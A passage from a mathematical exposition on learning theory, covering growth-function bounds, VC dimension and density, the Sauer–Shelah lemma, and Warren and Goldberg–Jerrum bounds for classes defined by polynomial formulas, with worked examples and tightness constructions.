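This equals C·m^k with C = (A/k)^k, which is below 1 whenever A < k. But a bound C·m^k that holds for every m ≥ 1 needs C ≥ 1, because a class produces at least one labeling of a single point. To write a normalised bound in this form, we therefore have to raise C to at least 1. For a fixed A, this discards the factor k^(−k), which increases the logarithm of the bound by about k·log k.

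Blumer and colleagues use the Sauer–Shelah lemma to show that a class of VC dimension d satisfies Π(m) ≤ m^d + 1 for every m, and Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and we try to recover it from these bounds. The first is at most 2·m^100, and solving 2^d ≤ 2·d^100 gives d ≤ 997. The second is the normalised form with k = 100 and A = e, and it gives the much tighter bound d ≤ 305.

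To solve the normalised form in general, assume A ≥ 2. If d < k, then d < 4k·log A, since log A ≥ 1. Otherwise 2^d ≤ (A·d/k)^k, and with t = d/k this becomes

t ≤ log A + log t.

If t ≤ A, the right-hand side is at most 2·log A. If t > A, it is below 2·log t, and t < 2·log t holds only for t between 2 and 4, so t < 4 ≤ 4·log A. In both cases

d ≤ 4k·log A.

For A ≥ 4, the same argument gives d ≤ 2k·log A, because 4 is then at most 2·log A. *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) uses this argument for classes defined by a formula with k real parameters. If the formula has s polynomial conditions with largest degree D, then A = 8e·D·s and the bound is d ≤ 2k·log(8e·D·s). This bound contains a k·log k term only if s or D grows with k.

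Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, solve the inequality more precisely. For A ≥ 16, their lemma gives

d ≤ k·log(2A·log A),

so the coefficient of k·log A falls from 2 to 1, at the price of a smaller term k·log(2·log A). They show that x − k·log(A·x/k) is not negative when x equals the claimed bound and that it increases from there on, so no larger x can satisfy the original inequality. The worked example fits this form with A = 300, because (300·m/3)³ = 10⁶·m³. The lemma of Bartlett and colleagues then gives d ≤ 36, only one above the exact answer.

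For the sample size, we substitute the normalised form into the classical bound. The condition is

εm/2 ≥ log(2/δ) + k·log(2A·m/k).

We now divide by k before solving. With u = εm/(2k), we have 2m/k = 4u/ε, and the condition becomes

u ≥ log(2/δ)/k + log(4A/ε) + log u.

The coefficient of log u is 1 instead of k, so the lemma adds only 4·log 4 = 8, where it previously added 4k·log 4k. Multiplying by 2k/ε gives

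m ≥ (4/ε)·(log(2/δ) + k·log(4A/ε) + 4k),

which is O((k·log(A/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε).

Any bound C·m^k with C ≥ 1 also has a normalised form, with A = k·C^(1/k). Then k·log A = k·log k + log C, which gives the two terms of the original bound. The k·log k term is necessary only if A has to grow like a power of k. If A stays constant as k increases, the VC dimension is at most proportional to k. The logarithm is necessary for some natural classes. Bartlett and colleagues report that neural networks with W parameters and piecewise constant activation functions have VC dimension of order W·log W.

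An early sample bound contained this avoidable logarithm. It concerned ε-nets, which are sets of points that meet every region of probability above ε in a given family. If the regions are the sets on which each hypothesis disagrees with the true rule, a sample that forms an ε-net contains a counterexample to every hypothesis with error above ε. In *ε-nets and simplex range queries* (1987), Haussler and Welzl proved that a random sample forms an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is the larger of (4/ε)·log(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log(8d/ε). As Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach point out in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for ε-nets*, the proof uses only that the number of labelings is O(m^d), and later work replaced log(d/ε) with log(1/ε).

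Blumer and colleagues obtained such an improvement by using (em/d)^d, which replaces log(8d/ε) with log(13/ε) in the second term. For d = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, Haussler and Welzl's formula gives about 1.30 million examples, and Blumer and colleagues' formula gives about 830,000. The ratio grows with d because only the older formula has d inside the logarithm.

### Classes that reach the bound

Without further information about the class, the bound d ≤ 2·log C + 4k·log 4k cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Let H be the class of all 2^n functions from a set of n points to {0, 1}. Classes of this form prove it. H shatters the whole set, so d = n, and its growth function is 2^m for m ≤ n and 2^n for larger m.

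If n is log C, rounded down, then Π(m) ≤ 2^n ≤ C ≤ C·m^k for every m ≥ 1, whatever k is. The class therefore satisfies the growth bound and has VC dimension about log C, so the bound on the VC dimension needs the log C term.

For the other term, let C = 2, let k ≥ 2 be a whole number, and let n be k·log k, rounded down. We need 2^m ≤ 2·m^k for m from 1 to n, or

m ≤ 1 + k·log m.

The right-hand side is a concave function of m, so we only need to check the ends of the range. At m = 1, both sides are 1. At m = n, n ≤ k·log k ≤ k·log n, because n is at least k. Beyond n, the growth function stays constant while 2·m^k keeps rising. This class therefore satisfies the growth bound with C = 2 and has VC dimension about k·log k, which is 33 for k = 10.

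The same argument gives the best possible bound. For any C ≥ 2 and k ≥ 1, let n be the largest whole number with 2^n ≤ C·n^k. The inequality m ≤ log C + k·log m holds at m = 1 and m = n, and so by concavity it holds in between. The class of all subsets of n points therefore satisfies the growth bound, and n is the largest VC dimension that the bound allows. In the worked example n = 35, so no argument that uses only Π(m) ≤ 10⁶·m³ can prove d ≤ 34. For k = 10 and C = 2, n = 60, while the lemma gives a bound of 214.

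The normalised bound is also tight up to a constant factor. Let n be k·log A rounded down, and take the class of all subsets of n points. This class satisfies Π(m) ≤ (A·m/k)^k for all m ≥ k, again by checking the ends of the range. At m = k the condition is 2^k ≤ A^k, which holds because A ≥ 2. At m = n it holds because 2^n ≤ A^k and n ≥ k. The largest possible VC dimension therefore lies between n and 4k·log A. The class with k·log k points fits the normalised form only if A is at least about k/log k, so the bound for that class is still at least of order k·log k.

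These classes also give lower bounds on sample size. The realizable PAC sample complexity of every class of VC dimension d is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, so even the best learner needs on the order of (log C)/ε examples for the class of all subsets of log C points, and on the order of (k·log k)/ε for the class of all subsets of k·log k points. Proving a smaller bound in either case would require knowing more about the class than C and k.

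## The exponent and the VC dimension are different numbers

A growth bound Π(m) ≤ C·m^k limits the VC dimension d, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the growth function in terms of d. A class therefore has finite VC dimension exactly when its growth function is at most some polynomial in m. But if we replace C·m^k with the Sauer–Shelah bound, the exponent becomes d, which may be much larger than k. For some classes, this replacement multiplies the number of examples in the ERM bound by ten or more.

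### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Let φ(m, d) be the number of ways to choose at most d of m points:

φ(m, d) = 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 + …,

with one term for each size from 0 to d. The lemma states that a class of VC dimension d satisfies Π(m) ≤ φ(m, d) for every m. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, a year after Vapnik and Chervonenkis's version with the larger exponent d + 1.

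The following proof, by induction on m, is the one that Assouad (1983), in *Densité et dimension*, gives. For m = 0 there is only the empty labeling, and φ(0, d) = 1. For larger m, take any m points and set one of them, x, aside. Each labeling of the remaining m − 1 points extends to x in one way or in two, depending on whether the class allows one label at x or both. The number of labelings of all m points is therefore the sum of two counts:

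- the labelings of the m − 1 points, of which there are at most φ(m − 1, d) by induction;
- those among them that occur with both labels at x.

If the labelings in the second count shatter some set of points, the whole class shatters that set together with x. They can therefore shatter at most d − 1 points, and by induction there are at most φ(m − 1, d − 1) of them. (If d = 0, there are none.) Finally,

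φ(m − 1, d) + φ(m − 1, d − 1) = φ(m, d),

because a choice of at most d points out of m either leaves x out or includes it.

Intervals on three points illustrate the step. Intervals produce all four labelings of the first two points. Three of these, 00, 01 and 11, can be followed by either label at the third point, while 10 can be followed only by 0. The total is 4 + 3 = 7, which matches the direct count. The three labelings that allow either label are those of a threshold class, whose VC dimension is one lower than that of intervals.

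To get the normalised form for m ≥ d ≥ 1, let b_i be the number of ways to choose exactly i of the m points. Since m/d ≥ 1, multiplying each b_i with i ≤ d by (m/d)^(d−i) does not make it smaller, so

φ(m, d) ≤ (m/d)^d · (b_0 + b_1·(d/m) + … + b_m·(d/m)^m) = (m/d)^d · (1 + d/m)^m ≤ (em/d)^d.

The equality is the binomial theorem, and the last step uses 1 + u ≤ e^u.

The lemma gives the best possible bound in terms of m and d alone. Assouad's example is the class of all sets of at most d points from an infinite set, which produces exactly φ(m, d) labelings of m points. Thresholds and intervals also reach the bound. Half-planes, which have d = 3, do not, because they produce at most 14 labelings of four points and φ(4, 3) = 15.

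### VC density

One missing labeling out of 15 looks like a detail, but for half-planes the gap widens with m. Aschenbrenner, Dolich and colleagues (2011), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis density in some theories without the independence property, I*, quote an exact formula for half-spaces, which in the plane comes to

Π(m) = m² − m + 2.

The growth function of half-planes is quadratic in m, although the bound φ(m, 3) is cubic. In l dimensions, half-spaces have VC dimension l + 1 and a growth function of order m^l. A half-space is defined by l + 1 coefficients, but multiplying them all by the same positive number gives the same half-space, so only l parameters are free.

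The *VC density* of a class is the infimum of the exponents k for which Π(m) ≤ C·m^k for some constant C. It is at most d by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Half-spaces in l dimensions have density l.

The density can also be far below d. Every finite class has density 0, because C = |H| works with exponent 0, but a finite class can have any VC dimension. So, as Assouad notes, no function of the density alone can bound d. He also proves that the union of two classes has the larger of their two densities, while its VC dimension can be as large as d₁ + d₂ + 1. For example, if we add 2^100 hypotheses to the thresholds on the line, one for each labeling of 100 fixed points, the VC dimension rises from 1 to at least 100 but the density stays at 1.

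The density does not depend on the constant C, so a low density alone does not mean that few examples are enough. If the threshold a is a 64-bit number, the class is finite and has density 0. But a bound with exponent 0 then requires log C to be about 64, while C = 2 is enough with exponent 1. A class usually has many valid pairs (k, C), and the pair with the smallest exponent may not give the best sample bound.

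### Two routes to a sample bound

In the realizable case, the classical bound guarantees that every ERM succeeds once

εm/2 ≥ log(2/δ) + log Π(2m).

The direct route bounds log Π(2m) by log C + k·log(2m). The indirect route first bounds the VC dimension d, then uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma to bound log Π(2m) by d·log(2em/d). Solving for m gives main terms of (k·log(1/ε) + log C)/ε for the direct route and d·log(1/ε)/ε for the indirect route. Since d can be as large as about log C + k·log d, the indirect route can multiply this whole sum, including log C, by log(1/ε). Filmus and colleagues take the direct route for this reason.

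In the running example with k = 3 and C = 10⁶, using d = 35 instead of the growth bound directly raised the number of examples from 14,404 to about 98,900. At m = 14,404 the growth bound allows 2^64 labelings of the 2m points, while the Sauer–Shelah lemma with d = 35 allows 2^389.

The class of all subsets of 35 points has d = 35 and satisfies this growth bound. Since the class is finite, it also satisfies the bound with k = 0 and C = 2^35, which makes 8,529 examples enough. Converting a growth bound into a VC dimension discards information that the sample bound could have used.

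### A class with a large gap

An infinite class with a large gap can be built from n fixed points and a separate infinite set Q. Let H contain every hypothesis that labels the fixed points arbitrarily and gives label 1 to at most k points of Q. Each hypothesis is a lookup table for the fixed points plus a short list of exceptions in Q.

This class shatters the n fixed points together with any k points of Q. Any larger set contains at least k + 1 points of Q, and no hypothesis labels all of those 1. Hence d = n + k. To bound the growth function, consider m points of which j are fixed points. They have 2^j·φ(m − j, k) labelings, so

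Π(m) ≤ 2^n·(em/k)^k for m ≥ k.

The VC density is k, and log C is about n. For n = 100 and k = 2, the VC dimension is 102. With δ = 0.01, the two routes give these sample sizes.

| ε | Direct route | Detour through d = 102 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,700 | 20,800 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 28,000 | 285,000 | 10.2 |
| 0.001 | 294,000 | 3,595,000 | 12.2 |

Classes with the same VC dimension can shatter different sets. One class with d = 102 consists of all sets of at most 102 points from an infinite set. The Sauer–Shelah bound has to cover this class, in which each of the 102 points can be anywhere in the sample. In the earlier example, 100 of the 102 points are always the same. They add 100 bits to log Π(2m) however large the sample is, and only the two free points contribute a logarithm of m.

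Filmus and colleagues point out that k·log(1/ε) dominates the direct bound as ε goes to zero, so the exponent determines the rate in the limit. In this example the limit is remote, since k·log(1/ε) reaches 100 bits only at ε = 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15). The ratio in the table tends to d/k = 51, but it is much smaller at any error rate of practical interest. At these error rates, the saving comes from not multiplying log C by log(1/ε).

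### What the direct route cannot save

A class with a large VC dimension and a small exponent must have a large C. Rearranging 2^d ≤ C·d^k gives

log C ≥ d − k·log d.

For d = 35 and k = 3, C has to be at least 801,000, so the million in the running example is close to the minimum. The same argument puts a lower limit on the sample bound. For 2m ≥ d, any valid growth bound satisfies C·(2m)^k ≥ 2^d, because 2m points can include a shattered set of size d. The condition on m then requires εm/2 ≥ d, so the direct route always gives at least 2d/ε examples. In the table's last row, this minimum is 204,000, and the direct route gives 294,000. Even the best learner needs on the order of d/ε examples, so the minimum is not a weakness of the method. The direct route can at most remove the factor log(1/ε) that multiplies d.

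For many natural classes it removes nothing, because the exponent equals d. A class is called *maximum* if it produces exactly φ(m, d) labelings of every set of m points. Johnson (2013), in *Some new maximum VC classes*, studies hypotheses that label x with 1 when

f₀(x) − a₁f₁(x) − … − a_n·f_n(x) > 0,

where the functions f₀, …, f_n are fixed and the coefficients a₁, …, a_n vary. If the functions are analytic (locally equal to their Taylor series) and linearly independent, the class has VC dimension n and is maximum on points in general position. Points drawn independently from a uniform or Gaussian distribution are in general position with probability 1. For such a class the growth function is φ(m, n), and the Sauer–Shelah lemma loses nothing.

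Disks in the plane have this form, with f₀ = −x² − y² and three coefficients that determine the centre and radius. Their density and VC dimension are both 3. Half-planes also have three coefficients and VC dimension 3, but without a fixed f₀, multiplying all three coefficients by a positive constant leaves the half-plane unchanged, so their density is only 2. Using the exact growth function for half-planes instead of (2em/3)³ modestly reduces the number of examples the classical bound requires, from about 10,000 to about 7,000 at ε = δ = 0.01.

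The detour can even give a smaller sample size if C is a crude overestimate. Suppose we know that Π(m) ≤ 10⁶·m³, and a separate argument proves d ≤ 4. The Sauer–Shelah lemma then gives a smaller sample size than the growth bound. If we can prove only d ≤ 5 or something weaker, the growth bound gives the smaller one. Both bounds are valid for every ERM, so we can always compute both and use the smaller.

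In the agnostic setting, the detour is usually the better route at small ε, because chaining removes its log(1/ε) factor.

### What values the density can take

The VC dimension is a whole number, but the density need not be. Assouad proves that the density is never strictly between 0 and 1. One can show this by choosing points one at a time. The points chosen so far have only finitely many labelings, so if the class is infinite, two different hypotheses must label them identically. These hypotheses differ at some other point, and adding that point increases the number of labelings by at least one. Therefore Π(m) ≥ m + 1 for every infinite class, and its density is at least 1.

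Aschenbrenner and colleagues cite a construction by Ron Blei that gives a class of density r for every real number r ≥ 1. Each hypothesis in that class assigns the label 1 to ⌈r⌉ points, where ⌈r⌉ is r rounded up to a whole number.

Some fractional densities come from ordinary geometry. Let the inputs be the points and the non-vertical lines of a plane. For each point p on a line q, let one hypothesis label p and q with 1 and everything else with 0. The VC dimension is 2. The number of labelings of m inputs depends mainly on how many pairs consist of a chosen point and a chosen line through it. In the real plane, a grid construction gives on the order of m^(4/3) such pairs, and by the Szemerédi–Trotter theorem no arrangement gives a higher order, so the density is 4/3.

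The answer changes if the coordinates come from an infinite number system that contains finite fields of unbounded size. Over a field with q elements there are q² points and q² non-vertical lines, and each line contains q points, so m = 2q² inputs have q³ incidences, which is of order m^(3/2). Two points lie on at most one common line, which rules out a higher order, so the density is 3/2. Assouad used finite planes in this way to give an example of density 3/2, following a suggestion by Péter Frankl. Aschenbrenner and colleagues showed that the density for any infinite field is 4/3 if the field has characteristic zero, as the real numbers do, and 3/2 otherwise.

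For classes defined by formulas, it is less clear which values the density can take. Aschenbrenner and colleagues asked whether the density is always rational when every class definable in the same structure has finite VC dimension, and suspected that it is not. *On the shatter function of semilinear set systems* (2025) reports the conjecture that it is. For many such structures, Aschenbrenner and colleagues prove that the density is at most the number of parameters in the formula.

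The infimum in the definition is not always attained. Let the inputs be the infinite 0/1 sequences with finitely many ones, and let each hypothesis assign the label 1 to exactly two sequences, which differ in a single place. Among the m = 2^r sequences whose ones all lie in the first r places, there are r·2^(r−1) = (m·log m)/2 such pairs. Aschenbrenner and colleagues show that the growth function is asymptotically (m·log m)/2. The density is therefore 1, but no constant C makes C·m an upper bound for all m. This hardly matters for learning, because the extra factor of log m adds only about log log m to log Π(2m).

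### Density as a count of distinguishable hypotheses

The density can also be described without labelings. Given a distribution on the inputs, the distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree. If the size of the largest set of hypotheses in the class that are pairwise more than ε apart grows like (1/ε)^t as ε shrinks, then t is the class's *entropy dimension* under that distribution. Richard Dudley showed that t is at most the density, and Assouad later proved that the supremum of t over all distributions equals the density.

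A finite version of the upper bound shows how the growth function enters. *Small classes have linear neighbourhood complexity* (2026) uses a form of Haussler's packing lemma for hypotheses on a finite set of points. If any two of them disagree on more than a fraction ε of the points, there are at most

2·Π(⌈4d/ε⌉)

of them, provided that ⌈4d/ε⌉ is no larger than the number of points. With Π(m) ≤ C·m^k this is of order (1/ε)^k for a fixed class. The VC dimension affects only the constant factor.

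Assouad observes that for half-spaces and Euclidean balls, the density equals the number of real parameters that matter, which is l for half-spaces in l dimensions and l + 1 for balls. This agreement depends on how the parameters enter the definition. Assouad constructs a norm on three-dimensional space whose balls have infinite VC dimension, although each ball is determined by three coordinates for its centre and one radius. The parallel slices of the unit ball include a scaled copy of every polygon that has rational vertices and is symmetric about the origin. By moving and rescaling the ball, we can make it meet a fixed plane in any of these polygons, and together they shatter arbitrarily large sets. Having only four parameters therefore doesn't guarantee a polynomial growth bound, because the shape itself can contain infinitely many patterns.

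## Parameters and formula size: where k and C come from

Assouad's norm shows that a class with only four real parameters can have infinite VC dimension. But the VC dimension is finite if a formula with finitely many polynomial conditions decides each label. Such a class has a growth bound whose exponent k is the number of parameters and whose constant C depends on k and on the number and degree of the conditions.

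Let a = (a₁, …, a_k) be the parameters of a hypothesis. To label an input x, we evaluate s polynomials in a, whose coefficients may depend on x, and note whether each one is positive, negative or zero. A formula built from "and", "or" and "not" then turns these s signs into a label. Let D be the largest degree of the polynomials.

For example, take a pattern of ten disks in the plane that can move and change size only as a whole. In the original pattern, disk i has centre p_i and radius r_i. After we scale the pattern by λ and shift it by c, a point x lies in disk i if

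|x − c − λp_i|² ≤ λ²r_i².

The hypothesis gives x the label 1 if at least one of these ten conditions holds. Its parameters are λ and the two coordinates of c, so k = 3, s = 10 and D = 2.

Only the degree in the parameters matters. For example, the condition a₁ + a₂·sin x ≥ 0 has degree 1, because sin x is a constant once x is fixed. *Clifford Circuits can be Properly PAC Learned if and only if RP=NP* (2022), which extends the argument below to quantum circuits, makes the same point about degree. The formula that combines the signs may also differ from one input to another.

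### Cells on a line

Substituting m fixed inputs into the test gives m·s polynomials in the parameters alone. If all these polynomials have the same signs at two parameter vectors, then both vectors give the same labeling. The number of labelings of the m inputs by the class is therefore at most the number of sign patterns of the polynomials.

With one parameter we can list the patterns. Suppose each input is a shop's opening hours, from u to v, and each hypothesis is a time a, which gives a shop the label 1 if it is open at that time. The test is the single condition (a − u)(a − v) ≤ 0, so k = 1, s = 1 and D = 2. For shops that open from 9 to 12, from 10 to 13 and from 11 to 14, the three polynomials have these signs:

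| Time a | (a − 9)(a − 12) | (a − 10)(a − 13) | (a − 11)(a − 14) | Labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 9 | + | + | + | 000 |
| 9 to 10 | − | + | + | 100 |
| 10 to 11 | − | − | + | 110 |
| 11 to 12 | − | − | − | 111 |
| 12 to 13 | + | − | − | 011 |
| 13 to 14 | + | + | − | 001 |
| after 14 | + | + | + | 000 |

At the six opening and closing times one polynomial is zero, but the labeling is the same as in one of the neighbouring intervals.

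In general, m shops have at most 2m opening and closing times, which cut the line into at most 2m + 1 intervals. The first and last intervals give the same labeling, with every shop closed. If one shop closes at the moment another opens, that moment may have its own labeling, but we can separate the two times by lengthening all the opening hours slightly, without losing any labeling. Staggered hours like those in the table reach the maximum, so Π(m) = 2m. Therefore Π(2) = 4 and Π(3) = 6, so d = 2.

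The same count works for any test with one parameter. The m·s polynomials have at most m·s·D roots between them, ignoring any polynomial that is zero everywhere, since it never changes sign. These roots cut the line into at most m·s·D + 1 open intervals. The labeling is constant on each interval, and each root can add one more labeling, so there are at most 2m·s·D + 1 labelings. This bound is linear in m, however complicated the formula is.

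A *cell* is a connected region of parameter space on which all the signs stay constant. There can be more cells than sign patterns but not fewer, so a bound on the number of cells also bounds the number of labelings. *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of the polynomial z² − 1, which cuts the line into five cells (three open intervals and two roots) but has only three signs.

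### Warren's theorem

With k parameters, the zeros of each polynomial usually form a curved surface in k-dimensional space, and these surfaces separate the cells. Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, bounded the number of sign patterns. Let N ≥ k polynomials in k variables have degree at most D, where D ≥ 1. Then the number of patterns in which no polynomial is zero is at most

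(4e·D·N/k)^k.

Counting corner points suggests why the bound has this form. In a typical arrangement, k surfaces meet at each corner, and there are at most (eN/k)^k ways to choose k surfaces out of N. If the k surfaces are flat, they meet in at most one point. If they have degree D, they typically meet in at most D^k points. This gives about (e·D·N/k)^k corners, and the number of cells is of a similar order. The factor k^(−k) appears because the order of the k chosen surfaces does not matter. For flat surfaces, the exact maximum number of open cells is φ(N, k), the sum from the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which is at most (eN/k)^k. Warren's bound for flat surfaces is 4^k times larger than (eN/k)^k.

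A formula may contain equations, so we also have to count patterns with zeros. Goldberg and Jerrum do this by replacing each polynomial P with the two polynomials P + η and P − η for a small η > 0. Pick one parameter vector for each sign pattern. There are only finitely many of these vectors, so we can choose η smaller than every nonzero value |P| at any of them. If P is positive at such a vector, both new polynomials are positive, and if P is negative, both are negative. If P is zero, one is positive and the other negative. Different patterns of the old polynomials therefore give different zero-free patterns of the new ones. Since there are now 2N polynomials, the bound for all sign patterns is

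(8e·D·N/k)^k.

If every condition is an inequality such as P ≥ 0, the doubling is unnecessary, because the sign of P + η is enough to distinguish P ≥ 0 from P < 0. The constant is then 4e instead of 8e. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) also reduces such two-way patterns to the zero-free case.

With N = m·s, the growth function satisfies

Π(m) ≤ (8e·D·s·m/k)^k for m ≥ k.

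This is the normalised form with A = 8e·D·s. For the ten-disk pattern and 100 points, it allows about 3·10¹² of the 2^100 (about 10³⁰) possible labelings. To get a bound C·m^k that holds for every m ≥ 1, we can take C = (8e·D·s)^k, which gives up the factor k^(−k). Then log C = k·log(8e·D·s), so C also depends on the number of parameters.

### From cells to the VC dimension

If the class shatters d points, then 2^d ≤ (8e·D·s·d/k)^k. The solution of the normalised inequality for A ≥ 4 gives

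d ≤ 2k·log(8e·D·s).

This is Goldberg and Jerrum's bound. Their proof omits the easy case d·s < k, where Warren's theorem does not apply because it requires at least as many polynomials as variables. The bound still holds in this case because d < k.

The table shows the bound for the pattern of ten disks, for a similar pattern of twenty, and for ten disks that move and change size independently. Each free disk has three parameters, so k = 30 for ten of them. The last column gives the largest d that satisfies the inequality itself.

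| Class | k | s | 2k·log(8e·D·s) | Largest d allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten disks in a fixed pattern | 3 | 10 | 52.6 | 37 |
| Twenty disks in a fixed pattern | 3 | 20 | 58.6 | 40 |
| Ten free disks | 30 | 10 | 525.9 | 371 |

Doubling s adds exactly 2k = 6 to the formula and about k = 3 to the solution of the inequality. Twice as many surfaces cut the same three-dimensional space into at most about 2³ times as many cells, so the logarithm of the count rises by at most about 3. More conditions only divide the same space more finely, while a new parameter adds a dimension that all the surfaces can cut. The bound on the VC dimension is therefore proportional to the number of parameters, with about log(s·D) bits per parameter, plus smaller terms.

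The sample sizes follow the same trend. For ε = δ = 0.01, the classical bound guarantees that every ERM succeeds with about 14,750 examples for the ten-disk pattern, 15,380 for the twenty-disk pattern and 133,000 for the ten free disks.

All the disk conditions are inequalities, so we could replace 8e with 4e. This lowers the formula's value by 2k, to 46.6 for the first class.

### Tests that a program computes

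For some tests, a program is a more natural description than a formula. A second theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum covers programs that take at most t steps. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two real numbers, compares a number with zero to decide which step comes next, or outputs the label. The theorem gives

d ≤ 2k·(2t + log 8e),

which is of order k·t.

The proof turns the program into a formula. An arithmetic step can at most double the degree, as squaring does, so after t steps the degree is at most 2^t. Each comparison splits the computation into two branches, so there are at most 2^t different comparisons. Setting D = s = 2^t in the first theorem gives log(8e·2^t·2^t) = 2t + log 8e. The number of cells grows no faster than D^k, so its logarithm grows no faster than k·log D, and a degree of 2^t adds only t bits per parameter. For k = 5 and t = 20, the formula may have about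 a million conditions of degree about a million, but d is at most 444.

Division needs more care than the original proof takes. Goldberg and Jerrum define the degree of a quotient p/q as the degree of p plus the degree of q. They then state that adding two quotients gives a degree of at most the sum of their degrees. This fails for

1/a + 1/(a + 1) = (2a + 1)/(a² + a),

where both terms have degree 1 and the result has degree 3. The rule does hold if the degree of p/q is the larger of the two degrees, which is the definition that Nguyen and Nguyen give. The constants in the theorem survive this change. At least one of the t steps is a comparison, so the quotient p/q in any comparison has degree at most 2^(t−1). Its sign is the sign of the polynomial p·q, whose degree is at most 2^t.

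The order k·t is optimal for t ≥ k. In Goldberg and Jerrum's example, each of the k parameters is a number between 0 and 1 with t binary digits. If we write the digits of all the parameters in a row, the input 2^(−p) has the p-th digit as its label. The program multiplies the input by 2^t until it reaches the right parameter, which takes about k rounds. It then doubles both the input and the parameter until the required digit appears before the binary point, which takes at most t more rounds. The digits can be chosen freely, so the class shatters all k·t inputs. Goldberg and Jerrum conclude that the information one can extract from a real number is proportional to the computing time.

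Running time can be a poor measure for simple tests. A program for half-spaces in l dimensions needs about 2l steps to compute a₁x₁ + … + a_l·x_l − a_(l+1), so the second theorem gives a bound of order l². The first theorem gives 2(l + 1)·log 8e, or about 8.9(l + 1), because the expression has degree 1 in the parameters and the program compares it with zero only once. The true VC dimension is l + 1. A later refinement by Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner (2022), which Nguyen and Nguyen restate, counts the degree Δ and the number Λ of different functions in the comparisons separately, and gives a bound of order k·log(Δ·Λ) whatever the running time.

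### Classes that need the logarithm

Some classes defined with a single condition have VC dimension of order k·log D, and others defined with conditions of degree 1 have VC dimension of order k·log s, so the logarithm of the formula size is not merely an artifact of the proof.

For the degree, we can use Chebyshev polynomials. The polynomial T_n has degree n and satisfies T_n(cos θ) = cos(nθ). The double-angle formula cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 therefore gives

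T_(2n)(a) = 2·T_n(a)² − 1.

Let r = ⌊log D⌋ + 1, so that the powers 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(r−1) are all at most D. An input x has k·r coordinates x_ji, with j from 1 to k and i from 0 to r − 1. The hypothesis with parameters a₁, …, a_k gives it the label 1 if

Σ x_ji·T_(2^i)(a_j) ≥ 0.

This is one condition of degree at most D in the parameters, and it is linear in x. An input with a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0 has label 1 exactly when T_(2^i)(a_j) ≥ 0. There are k·r such inputs, and the class shatters the set of them if, for every combination of signs, some number a gives T₁(a), T₂(a), T₄(a), …, T_(2^(r−1))(a) those signs.

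To find such a number, write y_i = T_(2^i)(a). Then y₀ = a and y_(i+1) = 2y_i² − 1, so

y_i = ±√((1 + y_(i+1))/2).

We choose the values backwards. Let the last one, y_(r−1), be 1/2 or −1/2, according to the sign we want. If y_(i+1) lies strictly between −1 and 1, the square root lies strictly between 0 and 1, so we can give y_i either sign and continue. The final value y₀ is the required a. For example, with D = 8, suppose we want T₁, T₂, T₄ and T₈ to have the signs +, −, +, −. Starting from −0.5, we get 0.5, then −0.866, and finally a = 0.259. Different parameters do not interfere with each other, so the class shatters all k·r inputs and

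d ≥ k·(⌊log D⌋ + 1).

For large D, even the constant in front of k·log D is correct. If D = 2^100, this class shatters 101 points per parameter, while the inequality with 4e allows about 110. The relative gap is larger for D = 8, where the class shatters 4 points per parameter and the inequality allows 9.7.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, use a related construction for tuning algorithms. Their polynomials map the integers 0, …, K − 1 to their binary digits. Degree at most K − 1 is enough, because polynomials of that degree can take any prescribed values at K points.

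For the number of conditions, thresholds are enough. Let K be a power of two and let each parameter a_j lie between 0 and K. The s = K − 1 conditions

a_j ≥ 1, a_j ≥ 2, …, a_j ≥ K − 1

determine the whole-number part of a_j, which has log K binary digits. For each parameter j and each digit position b, let one input have the b-th digit of this whole number as its label. The label depends on s conditions of degree 1. For K = 8, the last digit is 1 when a_j is in [1, 2), [3, 4), [5, 6) or [7, 8), and a formula can express this through the seven thresholds. To produce a given labeling, we read the desired labels for each parameter as a binary number and set a_j to that number. The labels 1, 0, 1, for instance, require a_j = 5. The class therefore shatters k·log(s + 1) inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen use this construction to show that their own bound needs a logarithm of the number of pieces of a loss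 function.

In the threshold construction, the formula that combines the conditions changes with the digit position. Goldberg and Jerrum achieve the same order of growth with one fixed formula, using de Bruijn sequences. A de Bruijn sequence of order v is a binary string that contains every word of length v exactly once. For example, 00110 contains the length-2 words 00, 01, 11 and 10. As we slide this string along the line, a fixed pair of neighbouring points receives all four combinations of digits, so one parameter, the string's position, shatters two points. In general, a string with 2^v + v − 1 digits shatters v points, and the formula needs only one equation for each 1 in the string.

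The larger of log D and log s is at least half of log(s·D), so when s·D is at least 2, one of the two constructions comes within a constant factor of the upper bound. For these classes, even the best learner therefore needs on the order of (k·log(s·D))/ε examples.

### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

Assouad's example of a class with infinite VC dimension has four parameters, but one parameter is enough. Let the inputs be real numbers, and let h_ω(x) = 1 if sin(ωx) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Goldberg and Jerrum point out that the class of all such functions h_ω has infinite VC dimension.

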